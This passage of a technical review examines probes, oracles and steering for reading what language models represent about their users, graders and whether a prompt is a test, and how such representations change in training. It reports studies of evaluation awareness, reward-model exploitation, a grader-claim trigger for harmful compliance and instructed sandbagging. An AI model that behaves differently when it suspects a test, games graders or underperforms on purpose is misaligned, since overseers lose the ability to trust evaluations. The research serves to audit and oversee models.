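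An oracle can also infer much more on its own than a linear probe can. If the activations record that the user mentioned "my patients", the oracle may infer that the user is a doctor even if the model under study never did. One way to check is to give the same kind of oracle the conversation as text. If it describes the user equally well from the text, its answers from activations are not evidence that the model had inferred who the user was.

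Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, tested oracles on questions with known answers. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to play a guessing game in which the model has a secret word, such as "moon", and must not say it, then asked oracles to name the word from the model's activations. An oracle trained only on the original Qwen3-8B named it 93% of the time when the model was giving hints. Because those hints could give the word away, Bersia and Gaintseva also took activations while the model wrote controlled or uninformative text. With these activations, the same oracle still did well on models trained to give hints, but did worse on models trained to refuse any request for the secret.

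For models that give hints and were fine-tuned only on the game, the table shows that an oracle does worse when it trains on activations from the model it will examine.

| Oracle trained on activations from | Named the secret word | Named it or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| A model with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

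The oracles often became worst at naming the one word that was present throughout their training. Linear probes could still decode the word inside the oracle, so the failure came when the oracle turned that information into an answer. For models trained to refuse, all the oracles did worse and the differences between them were smaller.

These experiments used secret words, not user traits, but the same could happen with an audience. If a chatbot always serves customers of one shop, an oracle trained on that chatbot's activations might learn to leave the customers out of its answers. Before drawing conclusions from an oracle not mentioning graders, for example, a researcher should check that it does mention them when the model has clearly been told about one.

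Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic described in 2026, could produce a description that includes the user's profession without anyone asking about it. As Bersia and Gaintseva explain, one part turns an activation into a description in words, and another part reconstructs the activation from that description. The reconstruction provides a check, since a description that allows a close reconstruction must contain much of the information in the activation. However, the user's profession may account for very little of what varies in an activation, so the reconstruction could be nearly perfect even if the description left the profession out or got it wrong. To trust a description of the user, a researcher would still need conversations where the right answer is known, and a steering test of the trait described.

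### Graders and other readers

A user is only one possible audience. During training, the only reader may be a reward model, a program that scores replies, and developers may use another program to monitor a model's work. Most of the evidence on whether models distinguish these readers comes from what the models write rather than from their activations.

An independent researcher tested this on a model that had been trained to exploit the biases of reward models. In each prompt, the researcher told the model that reward models, peer reviewers or general readers preferred some feature, such as bullet points or historical figures. In 750 replies for each kind of reader, the model included the preferred feature 80.0% of the time for reward models, 80.0% for peer reviewers and 78.4% for general readers.

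This suggests that the model doesn't follow a stated preference more readily when it comes from a reward model. But the model might follow any preference in the prompt, whoever holds it, and still represent the readers differently. The scoring was also crude. It counted any reply with more than three line breaks as using bullet points, so many replies may have passed without adapting to the stated preference. There was no comparison with prompts that stated no preference.

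A model can learn to treat a supposed grader differently. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) rewarded one model for answering harmful requests only when the user claimed to be one of its graders. The model learned to do so, although the claim had made no difference before this training. It may have learned to respond to the claim as a trigger phrase, so the result doesn't show that it had represented graders as an audience beforehand.

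### Who is the doctor?

A probe for the audience needs test messages in which the wording alone doesn't give the answer away. The following design is a proposal, using a customer who asks the shop's chatbot, "Is it safe to sleep in this knee brace?" The question never changes. Before it comes one of four sentences, each equally common:

| Sentence before the question | User comes first | Doctor comes first | User is a doctor |
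|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm a doctor and my sister is a teacher." | yes | yes | yes |
| "My sister is a teacher and I'm a doctor." | no | no | yes |
| "I'm a teacher and my sister is a doctor." | yes | no | no |
| "My sister is a doctor and I'm a teacher." | no | yes | no |

All four sentences contain the same nine words, so a classifier that only counts words can't do better than chance. Pairs of neighbouring words don't help a linear classifier either. The pair "and my" means the user comes first, and "doctor and" means the doctor comes first, but each is equally common whether or not the user is a doctor. The label depends on the combination of the two, as it did with the parcels and zips, so the classifier's AUROC is exactly 0.5.

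Every message in this test mentions both professions, so a probe trained to tell doctors from teachers can pass only by using the connection between the profession and the person, not by detecting which profession is mentioned.

A classifier based on three-word sequences can still solve the task, because "I'm a doctor" occurs only when the user is a doctor. The design also needs many ways of saying the same thing, with some kept out of training. One held-out wording might be "I've practised medicine for years, while my sister works in a school." The researcher should train the text baselines on the same wordings as the probe and test them on the same held-out ones. The baselines should also include an untrained network.

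Crossing the wordings with different requests helps to explain a failure. Suppose there are 40 wordings and 25 requests, and each combination comes in the four versions above, which makes 4,000 messages. The researcher holds out 10 wordings and 5 requests:

| | 20 training requests | 5 new requests |
|---|---|---|
| 30 training wordings | 2,400 messages, used for fitting | 600 |
| 10 new wordings | 800 | 200 |

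If the probe works on the 600 messages but fails on the 800, it depends on particular wordings. If the reverse happens, it depends on particular requests. The 200 messages in the last cell are the hardest test.

Those 200 messages contain only 10 new wordings, so they are not 200 independent tests. Calculating an AUROC for each wording separately is safer. A probe that has learned nothing is about equally likely to score above or below 0.5 on any one wording, so if the wordings are otherwise unrelated, it would score above 0.5 on all ten about once in 1,024 tries.

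### The user, the reader and anyone else

A probe that passes these tests might still detect only that "doctor" goes with "I" grammatically, which isn't quite the same as detecting whom the model is writing for. The next set of messages separates the two. Each sentence again comes before the question about the knee brace.

| Sentence before the question | Contains "I'm a doctor" | User is a doctor | Reader is a doctor |
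|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm a doctor." | yes | yes | yes |
| "My sister is a doctor." | no | no | no |
| "The leaflet starts, 'I'm a doctor.'" | yes | no | no |
| "I'm a doctor. Write your answer for my patient." | yes | yes | no |
| "Write your answer for my sister, who is a doctor." | no | no | yes |

A probe for the phrase gives high scores to the first, third and fourth messages. A probe for the user's profession gives high scores to the first and fourth. A probe for the reader's profession gives high scores to the first and last. The scores will be less clear with real messages, and each row needs many wordings.

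The labels in this table come from the text, but the model may misread a message or doubt the user's claim. The researcher can ask the model in a separate run whether the user is a doctor, as Holmov and colleagues did. If the model's answer differs from the label and the probe's score matches the answer, the probe is more likely to be reading what the model believes. The researcher can take the activation at the end of the user's message, before any such question, so that the question doesn't prompt the model to work out the answer there.

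The same approach works for graders. The message "I grade chatbots and my sister sells shoes" can be paired with "I sell shoes and my sister grades chatbots." Both mention grading, so a probe can't succeed by detecting the topic. When the reader is a program, the chatbot's instructions could include the sentence "The grading program will read this reply and the billing program will store the order," with the two programs swapped in half the cases.

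A researcher can test whether the model uses what the probe reads by patching the activation along the probe's direction from one version of the message into the other. If the direction represents the user's profession, copying that component from the doctor's message into the teacher's should make the advice about the knee brace more technical. It should not change the answer when the user asks, "What does my sister do for a living?" The researcher can compare these results with the effects of patching along a random direction of the same length or, for a stricter comparison, along the direction for another trait of the user, such as age.

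## Can a probe show that the model tells a test from ordinary use?

Developers test a model to find out how it will behave in ordinary use, but they learn little about this if the model behaves differently whenever a prompt looks like a test. A shop might try its chatbot on 500 invented complaints and get a fair refund offer every time, then see different behavior after launch. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested.

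The wording around a request changes what models do. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 35 open models 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of them. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the researchers added that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when they instead added that the situation was real, so these results don't show that the models treat tests differently from ordinary use.

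Asking a model whether it is being tested suggests that it is, so researchers have looked in the activations for information that separates test prompts from ordinary ones. They call this evaluation awareness, though the term does not imply conscious awareness here.

### The usual method

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, set the pattern for later studies. They worked with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and built a difference-of-means direction as follows:

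1. Write a question about being tested, such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM eval process?", with the options yes and no. Make two copies, one for each answer.
2. Record the activation at the answer letter in each copy, and compute the difference of means at every layer.
3. To score a new prompt, multiply the activation at each of its tokens by this direction and average the results.

The new prompts came from the Situational Awareness Dataset, in which 200 prompts are labeled as tests and 200 as ordinary use. The direction reached an AUROC of 0.816 at layer 23. A random direction at the same layer scored 0.517, while prompt length scored 0.584 and the number of special characters scored 0.598. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the probe had learned meaningful features of evaluation.

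These controls are weaker than they look. The 0.816 is the best result from 80 layers, chosen on the same 400 prompts, while the random direction was tested at only one layer. Random directions also average about 0.5 on any data, because a direction and its reverse are equally likely to be drawn, and if one has an AUROC of 0.6, the other has 0.4. The average therefore doesn't show how well a typical random direction separates the prompts.

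The text baselines were too simple as well. The dataset's test prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions, and its ordinary prompts are requests from real users. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, trained a classifier on word counts and got an AUROC of 0.993. The classifier associated words such as "choices" with tests and words such as "write" with ordinary use. Unlike the probe, it learned from the dataset's own labels, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. But word counts alone separate these prompts almost perfectly, so even a perfect score on them couldn't show that a probe reads more than their format.

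This also affects Nguyen and colleagues' result on four collections of prompts for testing deception. The probe classified between 37% and 100% of each collection as test-like, which they took as a sign that such tests look artificial to models. They also noticed that prompts classified as tests often contain more structure or formatting, and that the probe often classifies maths questions from real users as tests. Structure or formatting may also explain the results for the four collections.

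### Two claims about model size

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied the method to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model the score

$$\max_\ell \,\lvert \mathrm{AUROC}_\ell - 0.5 \rvert,$$

the greatest distance from guessing at any layer $\ell$. They reported that it rises with model size as a power law, and that this could be used to forecast deceptive behaviour in larger models.

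The score is the same for an AUROC of 0.3 as for one of 0.7, so a direction can score well even if it separates the two groups the wrong way round. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, for example, averaging over a prompt's tokens gave an AUROC of about 0.3 in the middle and late layers of Nemotron3-49B. The direction ranked most test prompts as more ordinary than the real users' requests, but it would still score 0.2.

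Chaudhary and colleagues left the Qwen models out of their main analysis because their scores didn't rise with model size and the smaller models scored unusually high. They cited reports that Qwen models had seen benchmark questions in training. They also found that GPT-OSS-20B's peak score depended heavily on the chat template, the fixed text that marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends.

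In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) included Qwen and tested more sizes within each family. The table gives each model's best AUROC and the depth of the layer where it occurred, with 0 for the start of the model and 1 for the end. The last column gives the model's accuracy when asked to sort the same prompts into tests and ordinary use.

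| Model | Parameters | Best probe AUROC | Depth | Model's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 | 0.560 |
| | 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 | 0.492 |
| | 3B | 0.792 | 0.97 | 0.475 |
| | 7B | 0.690 | 0.56 | 0.590 |
| | 14B | 0.754 | 0.02 | 0.615 |
| | 32B | 0.730 | 0.03 | 0.588 |
| Gemma 2 | 2B | 0.756 | 0.89 | 0.770 |
| | 9B | 0.660 | 0.98 | 0.610 |
| | 27B | 0.586 | 0.30 | 0.507 |
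| Llama 3.2 | 1B | 0.873 | 0.38 | 0.508 |
| | 3B | 0.694 | 0.43 | 0.515 |

In Gemma 2 the AUROC falls with size, and in Qwen 2.5 it goes up and down. Manek concluded that there is no universal power law and that larger models represent the distinction in earlier layers. He found no sign that the models had memorised the dataset, either when he had them complete its questions from the first 60% of the text or when he measured how well they predicted the wording.

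The two studies therefore report opposite relationships with model size, but their main results come from different models. Chaudhary and colleagues drew theirs from Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Phi-3 and GPT-OSS, while Manek used Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2. Both studies tested Qwen 2.5, and neither found a steady rise with size there.

### Thirty-six framings of the same tasks

Noël's study keeps the models and tasks fixed and changes only the framing. He wrote six framings that present a task as a test and six that present it as ordinary use. One test framing describes a trial session that an oversight team watches live. One ordinary framing describes an agent halfway through a job for a user and includes the sentence "There is no grader in this loop."

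Noël paired each test framing with each ordinary one, making 36 pairs. For each pair, he put identical task text inside both framings and took the difference of the mean activations as a direction. He scored the 36 directions in four sizes of Qwen 2.5 on the Situational Awareness Dataset, using the formula above. The three pairs in the table share the oversight framing and differ only in the ordinary one. The last column gives the correlation between the score and the logarithm of the model's size.

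| Ordinary framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent halfway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Request from another program | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher would have reported that evaluation awareness grows with model size if they had used only the first framing, and that it shrinks if they had used only the last. Across all 36 pairs, the correlation ranges from −0.99 to +0.94 and is positive in 21 pairs and negative in 15.

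Correlations based on four models could be noise, so Noël split the 400 prompts into halves and calculated each pair's slope against size separately in each half. The slopes correlated at 0.776, or 0.874 after a standard correction for using only half the prompts, so the choice of prompts doesn't explain the differences between framings. Both halves use the same four models, so this check doesn't test whether the slopes would hold for others. In two other families, some correlations were again positive and others negative, but more of them were positive (67% for six sizes of Qwen3 and 83% for four sizes of OLMo-2).

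The directions also depend on the framing. Directions fitted on different tasks with the same pair of framings have a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while those from different pairs average 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Noël attributes 27% of the variation in the directions to something common to all the framings, 40% to the particular test framing and 32% to the particular ordinary framing.

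The 0.9995 is partly a result of the design. The task text is identical in both framings, so the subtraction removes most of what is specific to the task, and the direction from a single task already has a cosine of 0.99 with the full direction. In Manek's set of questions, where the items differ in wording, the direction from a single item has a cosine of only 0.14 with the full direction. A direction that hardly changes from task to task may therefore capture very precisely how the framings differ in wording.

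Noël considers the objection that he wrote unusually diverse framings and then measured their diversity. He answers that the correlations in both published studies lie within the range he found. But that range covers almost every possible correlation, so nearly any published value would fall inside it. His better evidence is that all the framings are plausible descriptions of a test or of ordinary use, and the usual method gives no reason to prefer one over another.

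### How many framings does a comparison need?

A framing can change how models rank if it raises some models' scores more than others. If it raised every score by the same amount, comparisons between models would still be fair. Generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for measurements that depend on choices like the framing, separates these two effects by dividing the variance of the scores into parts. It also estimates how reliably the measurement would rank the models if someone repeated it with new framings and prompts.

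Let $V_m$ be the variance due to real differences between models. Let $V_f$ be the variance from models responding differently to different framings, $V_p$ the variance from models responding differently to different blocks of test prompts, and $V_r$ what is left over. With scores averaged over $k$ framings and $n$ blocks, the generalizability coefficient is

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{V_m}{V_m + \dfrac{V_f}{k} + \dfrac{V_p}{n} + \dfrac{V_r}{kn}}.$$

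It is 1 if the scores differ only because the models differ, and close to 0 if the models' ranking depends almost entirely on the choice of framing and prompts. Researchers often ask for at least 0.80.

Suppose the variance is 4 for models, 12 for the interaction between models and framings, 1 for the interaction between models and prompts, and 3 for the rest. With one framing and one block, the coefficient is 4/(4 + 12 + 1 + 3) = 0.20. Raising the number of framings to ten increases it to 4/(4 + 1.2 + 1 + 0.3), or about 0.62.

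| Framings | Blocks of prompts | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.24 |
| 1 | unlimited | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.75 |
| 14 | 10 | 0.80 |

With a single framing, no number of test prompts raises the coefficient above 0.25, because the 12 stays in the denominator.

Noël's results for Qwen 2.5 are worse than this example. The model accounts for only 0.8% of the variance in the scores, and the variance from models and framings is 13.4 times that from models and prompts. The coefficient for one framing is 0.018. Unlimited prompts would raise it to 0.021 and unlimited framings to 0.541, neither of which reaches 0.80. If the models differed as much as the published scores suggest, about nine framings would be enough to reach 0.80.

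That count treats Noël's 36 pairs of framings as independent samples, but the pairs reuse the same six test framings and six ordinary ones. The coefficient for the whole design is 0.257 when the calculation accounts for this overlap, compared with 0.629 when it treats the pairs as independent.

These figures are rough because they come from only four models. When Noël applied the same calculation to three families, the single-framing coefficient was 0.012 for Qwen 2.5, 0.067 for Qwen3 and 0.263 for OLMo-2. Framings affected the comparison more than prompts did in all three families, and no coefficient came near 0.80.

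Results also depend on choices that papers rarely mention. Noël wrote 12 versions of the method that all fit the published descriptions but differed in details such as which layers and tokens to include and how to encode line breaks. These choices accounted for 27.5% of the variance, the largest single part. At one point in the project, changing how line breaks were encoded reversed the sign of a main result.

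### Scoring a direction that has no meaning

The score is the highest across many layers and ignores the sign, so even a direction that contains no information about tests will score above zero, by an amount that depends on the data. Multiple-choice questions and user requests differ in so many ways that a random direction is likely to pick up some of the difference. Noël found that random directions average an AUROC of about 0.60 at a single layer when the sign is ignored.

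For a stricter comparison, he kept Manek's questions and method and removed only what gives the direction its meaning. Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the activations for the two answers to question $i$. The control direction is

$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,(a_i - b_i),$$

where each $s_i$ is +1 or −1 at random. Half the questions now count backwards on average, so the direction no longer points consistently from one answer to the other. This adapts the idea of random labels to a direction that nobody trained on the test prompts.

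Noël compared such control directions with the published scores for the four smaller Qwen 2.5 models. He ran the comparison twice because Manek's released code formats the prompts in two ways and doesn't record which one produced the published figures. The controls' scores were 70% to 116% of the published ones. Only one model scored at least two standard deviations above its control under the first format, and two others did under the second. The published score for the 7-billion-parameter model, 0.190, was below its control's score under both formats.

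Noël found the same problem on a similar task, where word counts separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of 0.993. Across 11 combinations of model and concept, only three directions scored clearly above their controls.

### Which published claims survive?

Noël reanalysed both studies using their released data. For Chaudhary and colleagues, he estimated how much of each score came from picking the best layer and subtracted it. The correlation with model size fell only from +0.600 to +0.561, so their result holds after this correction. He couldn't test it against control directions, because that would have meant running all 15 models. The correction also doesn't show what would happen with other framings.

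Manek's claim about depth was less well supported. The AUROC is often nearly the same at many layers, so small changes in the data can move the best layer a long way. When Noël resampled the prompts, the best layer moved across 26% of the model in the median case and 83% in the worst. The depth may still change with model size, but the best layer's position is too unstable to show whether it does.

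The reanalysis also offers a way to test Chaudhary and colleagues' reason for excluding Qwen. If the smaller models scored high because they had seen the test questions in training, they should score high with any framing. Among Noël's four Qwen models, the smaller ones outscored the larger ones with half of the 36 pairs. High scores in small models are therefore not good evidence of contamination, though this result doesn't rule it out.

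Noël attributes the disagreement over the sign to framing. His experiment shows that framing can reverse the sign, but framing probably doesn't explain why these two studies disagree, because they appear to use the same prompts. Chaudhary and colleagues used 203 pairs from Nguyen and colleagues, and Manek's set, which also has 203 pairs, appears to be the same one. Differences in the models or in the formatting around the prompts are more likely causes. The data may also contain an error. Noël reports that two released score files seem to have their layers and prompts swapped, and that the sign of the published relationship depends on which arrangement is correct. He has asked the authors about this.

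### A flawed measurement or a missing representation?

Noël says explicitly that his criticism applies to the measuring method. Scores from a single framing can't support comparisons between models, but a model may still represent the difference between tests and ordinary use. The 27% of variation that all his directions share could represent this difference, or something else the framings have in common, such as the mention of graders and supervisors.

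Answering this question requires prompts whose format doesn't reveal whether they are tests. Nayan and colleagues used such a set, published by Devbunova in 2026, which contains tests and ordinary requests, each in both benchmark and casual style. Models asked to classify prompts themselves lost most of their ability to do so when style no longer indicated purpose. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct had an AUROC of 0.676 on ordinary transcripts and 0.508 on this set.

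Nayan and colleagues also tried difference-of-means directions on the set, in ten Gemma models. AUROCs were between 0.631 and 0.752 at the best layers, but between 0.459 and 0.601 when averaged over all layers. Without control directions scored at their own best layers, it is unclear how much of the best-layer scores is due to luck. According to Nayan and colleagues, Devbunova's own study found that standard probes mostly track format, but that probes trained on pairs in which format and purpose vary independently do detect purpose.

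Another of their results has a simpler explanation than the robust representation it seems to support. They trained a logistic probe on prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset and tested it on altered versions of other prompts. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's accuracy fell from 0.575 to as low as 0.338, while the probe's AUROC stayed above 0.98. They concluded that the changes damage the model's answer but leave its representation intact.

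However, these changes only added the same instructions to every prompt. A linear classifier based on word counts would shift every prompt's score by the same amount and rank the prompts exactly as before. Since word counts alone reach 0.993 on the original prompts, the probe's success on the altered ones doesn't show that it reads anything more than the words.

### Do the scores match what models write?

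If a probe reads whether a model takes a prompt to be a test, we might expect its score to predict when the model mentions being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* checked this in six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. The probe's direction comes from 16 pairs of prompts that differ in whether the model is talking to a real user or an AI evaluator. The study collected three responses to each of 1,000 prompts from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, and had GPT-5.4 rate from 0 to 3 how clearly each response showed awareness of a test.

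The models rarely mentioned tests, and at least 93.9% of each model's responses were rated 0. The correlation between the probe's score and the rating was at most 0.19 across all layers and models. The study concludes that what models represent is only weakly linked to what they express.

A correlation of 0.19 is less weak than it sounds when nearly all the ratings are 0. If a share $p$ of the responses mention a test and the rest don't, even a probe that ranks every one of them first has a rank correlation of only

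$$\sqrt{3p(1-p)}.$$

This is 0.41 for the model that mentioned tests most often (in 6.1% of responses) and 0.07 for Nemotron3-49B (0.17%). The study's highest correlation, 0.188 for Qwen3-32B, is equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.74 for telling responses that mention a test from the others.

Random directions are the better comparison, and they support the study's conclusion. When the best layer was also chosen for them, they reached 0.134 on Qwen3-32B, equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.67. They did better than the probe in four of the six models.

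Even so, this was a hard test for the probe, because all 1,000 prompts came from a benchmark and it had to rank tests against one another instead of separating them from ordinary requests. The ratings are also uncertain. When the same judge used a scale from 0 to 100 and looser instructions, it rated 57 to 67% of responses from the post-trained Olmo models above zero, compared with 3 to 6% under the stricter instructions. Most of the extra responses commented on the task or an assigned role but didn't mention a test, which suggests that the stricter ratings are better. Nobody compared either set with human ratings.

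When asked directly, models also give answers that don't match the probes. In Manek's results, the two Qwen models with the highest probe AUROCs, 0.791 and 0.792, did no better than guessing when they sorted the prompts themselves. Nayan and colleagues compared six measures of evaluation awareness across 32 to 36 models and found that only one of the 15 correlations between them was significant. The correlation between the probes' scores and the models' own ability to recognise tests was −0.11.

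The significant correlation, −0.79, was between two measures of behaviour. Models that were better at recognising tests changed their responses to harmful requests less when the framing changed. The correlation was about as strong after the researchers controlled for model size. If recognising a test were what makes models change their behaviour, one would expect the models that were better at it to change their responses more.

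### What steering changes

A probe's direction could affect a model's behaviour even if the probe's score doesn't predict what the model writes. The three studies that steered along such directions got very different results.

| Study | Where they steered | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | One layer of Llama-3.3-70B | Recovered under 5% of the accuracy lost to deliberate underperformance |
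| *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* | One layer at a time, four models | Raised the average rating for mentioning tests by about 0.2 to 1.5 points |
| Nayan and colleagues | One layer, three models | Changed the AUROC for recognising tests by at most 0.017 |
| Nayan and colleagues | Three layers of Llama-3.1-8B | Lowered that AUROC by 0.123 |

Nguyen and colleagues instructed the model to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. If the model underperforms because it treats the questions as a test, steering its activations towards ordinary use should restore its accuracy. Steering recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy (about two percentage points), whereas adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt recovered 83%.

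They also steered with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many components, only a few of which are active at once. The best feature recovered 25%, but one for Japanese emoticons recovered 22%, so partial recovery doesn't show that a feature is related to tests. An explicit instruction to underperform may also be a poor case to study, since the model can follow it without taking the questions for a test.

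In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, steering raised the average rating most in Qwen3-8B, by about 1.5. It raised the rating by 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B, while Qwen3-32B's results were irregular and included empty responses. Steering the other way made little difference because the ratings were already close to zero.

At each model's highest steering strength, the added vector was at least 60% as long as a typical activation, far above the 5% limit in the earlier study of task preferences. The experiments also included no comparison with steering along random directions. Because the direction comes from prompts that mention an AI evaluator, adding it may only make the model more likely to write about evaluators and tests.

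Nayan and colleagues used random directions as a control when they steered three layers of Llama-3.1-8B. A random direction changed the AUROC for recognising tests by 0.009, compared with 0.123 for the real one, so general disruption doesn't explain the effect. They conclude that steering has to act on several layers to work. But they compared one layer in three models with three layers in a fourth, so the difference could also come from the model. A direct test would steer one layer and then three in the same model.

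The same three-layer steering also changed how often harmful requests succeeded. Pushing towards "test" raised the success rate by 7.5 percentage points, and pushing towards "ordinary use" lowered it by the same amount. This is the opposite of the usual worry, which is that models behave better when they detect a test. It also differs from the result when Nayan and colleagues mentioned a grader in the prompt, where models on average complied with fewer harmful requests. The direction therefore affects safety, but apparently not in the same way as telling a model that it is being graded. To find out which part of the direction is responsible, researchers could repeat the experiment with directions from several framings and check whether pushing towards "test" still makes the model less safe.

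## How does a representation change during training?

Most of the probes described so far read activations from finished models, so they can't show when a representation appeared or whether the training that turned a base model into an assistant altered it. To find out, researchers repeat their measurements on several checkpoints from one training run. Suppose the shop fine-tunes its chatbot on old conversations, and the AUROC of its probe for complaints rises from 0.80 to 0.90. The fine-tuning may have added information about complaints or only made existing information easier to read. Even if the AUROC had stayed at 0.80, the representation could still have changed.

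### Three ways to compare checkpoints

Researchers can train a new probe on each checkpoint's activations (a refitted probe) to test whether the property is decodable there along any direction. They can train a probe on one checkpoint and apply it unchanged to another (a frozen probe) to test whether the old direction still works. They can also measure the angle between the directions fitted on the two checkpoints, usually as a cosine similarity.

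The table shows what to expect in four simple cases, with the frozen probe fitted on the earlier checkpoint.

| What happened to the property | Refitted probe | Frozen probe | Angle between directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gained | Rises from 0.5 | Stays near 0.5 | Uninformative, because the old direction is noise |
| Lost | Falls to 0.5 | Falls to 0.5 | Uninformative, because the new direction is noise |
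| Moved to another direction | Stays high | Falls | Large |
| Left in place, but the model reads it differently | Stays high | Stays high | Small |

In the last case only the model's behaviour changes, so researchers have to measure its answers as well. Real training usually mixes these cases.

The frozen probe can also perform poorly even when the angle is small. Suppose an activation has one component that is 1 for complaints and 0 for other messages, and a second, unrelated component that follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10. The direction (1, 0) separates the messages perfectly. A direction 10 degrees away has a cosine of 0.98 with (1, 0), but its AUROC is only about 0.66 because it picks up too much of the second component.

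### Early pretraining studies

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, fitted new probes at each of 360 pretraining checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model that is now dated. They probed for five properties, including truth and toxicity, with one probe for each of the model's 32 layers, which made 11,520 probes per property. Accuracy rose early in pretraining and then fluctuated. One of the properties, whether someone had changed the case of 5% of a sentence's letters, did not require much learning, since a short program could detect it.

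They also took a difference-of-means direction from a checkpoint halfway through pretraining and used it to steer AmberChat, a chat model later fine-tuned from the same run. This raised the share of answers judged truthful from 39% to 73%, while a direction from AmberChat itself raised it to 70%. So the earlier direction still had an effect after fine-tuning. But the same steering cut toxic output from 9.2% to 3.6%, so the direction may affect more than truthfulness.

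### Can a probe read the answer before the model gives it?

In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) trained small transformers of up to 151 million parameters on eight tasks, such as sorting and multiplication. A linear probe on the last layer could extract the right answer at checkpoints where the model could not yet produce it.

Part of this delay comes from how Billa measured the model's ability. Billa counted a task as learned once accuracy stayed at 50% or more for three checkpoints in a row. But the probability the model gave to the right answer had already passed the midpoint of its rise 3 to 15 times earlier in training, when accuracy was typically still 0 to 15%.

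Billa also measured how many dimensions the activations effectively use. If $\bar\sigma_i$ is the share of the $i$-th singular value in their total, the measure is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i \bar\sigma_i \log \bar\sigma_i\Big),$$

which equals $k$ when $k$ directions have equal shares. It dropped sharply and then recovered before the models learned the hard tasks. However, the drop came within the first 1,000 or so steps for every task, and the hard tasks took thousands of steps to learn, so it was bound to come first.

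A similar delay appears in larger models. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) used prompts that pair several items with one-word tasks, followed by distracting text and a question about one item's task. With six pairs, guessing at random among the listed tasks is right 16.7% of the time. Refitted probes became more accurate during pretraining in Pythia models with 1, 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, but not in two smaller ones. In one analysis of the 1.4-billion-parameter model, probe accuracy rose from 26.1% to 97.2%, while the accuracy of the model's answers reached only 61.0%. The probe was right on 95.3% of the prompts that the final checkpoint got wrong.

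Information about the correct answer can reach a model's output even when the model answers wrongly. Ravulapalli and Chadha give an example. Let the correct answer $Z$ be 0 or 1, equally often, and let the model's logits for answers 0 and 1 be 0 and $Z-2$, respectively. The second logit is always −2 or −1, so the model always answers 0, even when $Z$ is 1. Yet adding 2 to the second logit gives $Z$ exactly.

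A fairer comparison is therefore between a decoder that receives the final activation and one that receives the logits of all the candidate answers. On 193 prompts that the last checkpoint got wrong, the activation decoder was right 14.0% of the time and the logit decoder 18.1%, so the test detected no extra information in the activation. Both scores are far below 95.3%, probably because this test used new wordings and only 20 training examples per answer. Although the test is weak, it suggests that we can't readily infer a faulty output stage from a good probe and a wrong answer.

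Trends in steering results can also be misread. At step 8,000 of 143,000, steering the 1.4-billion-parameter model towards the correct answer repaired 239 of 298 errors, while steering it towards the probe's answer repaired only 56. By the end of training, steering towards the correct answer repaired 241 of 271 errors, and steering towards the probe's answer repaired 174. The second number probably rose because the probe got better at choosing the target. Someone who had steered only towards the probe's answer might have concluded instead that the model had just begun to respond to the direction. Ravulapalli and Chadha point out that these totals can't settle which explanation is right. The steered layer also differed between checkpoints.

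### Features shared between checkpoints

Probes can follow only the properties that a researcher has labeled. A crosscoder finds features without labels, by training one sparse autoencoder on the activations of several checkpoints together. In Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, the features $f$ and the reconstructed activation $\hat x_c$ for checkpoint $c$ are

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c W^c_{\text{enc}} x_c + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat x_c = W^c_{\text{dec}} f + b^c_{\text{dec}}.$$

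ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

$$\sum_c \lVert x_c - \hat x_c\rVert^2 + \sum_c\sum_i f_i\,\lVert W^c_{\text{dec},i}\rVert,$$

where the second sum keeps most features at zero. All checkpoints share the same features, but each has its own output vector $W^c_{\text{dec},i}$ for feature $i$. If that vector is close to zero for one checkpoint, the feature plays little part there. If it is long at two checkpoints but points in different directions, the feature has moved. A crosscoder can still match it across the two, whereas a frozen probe would fail.

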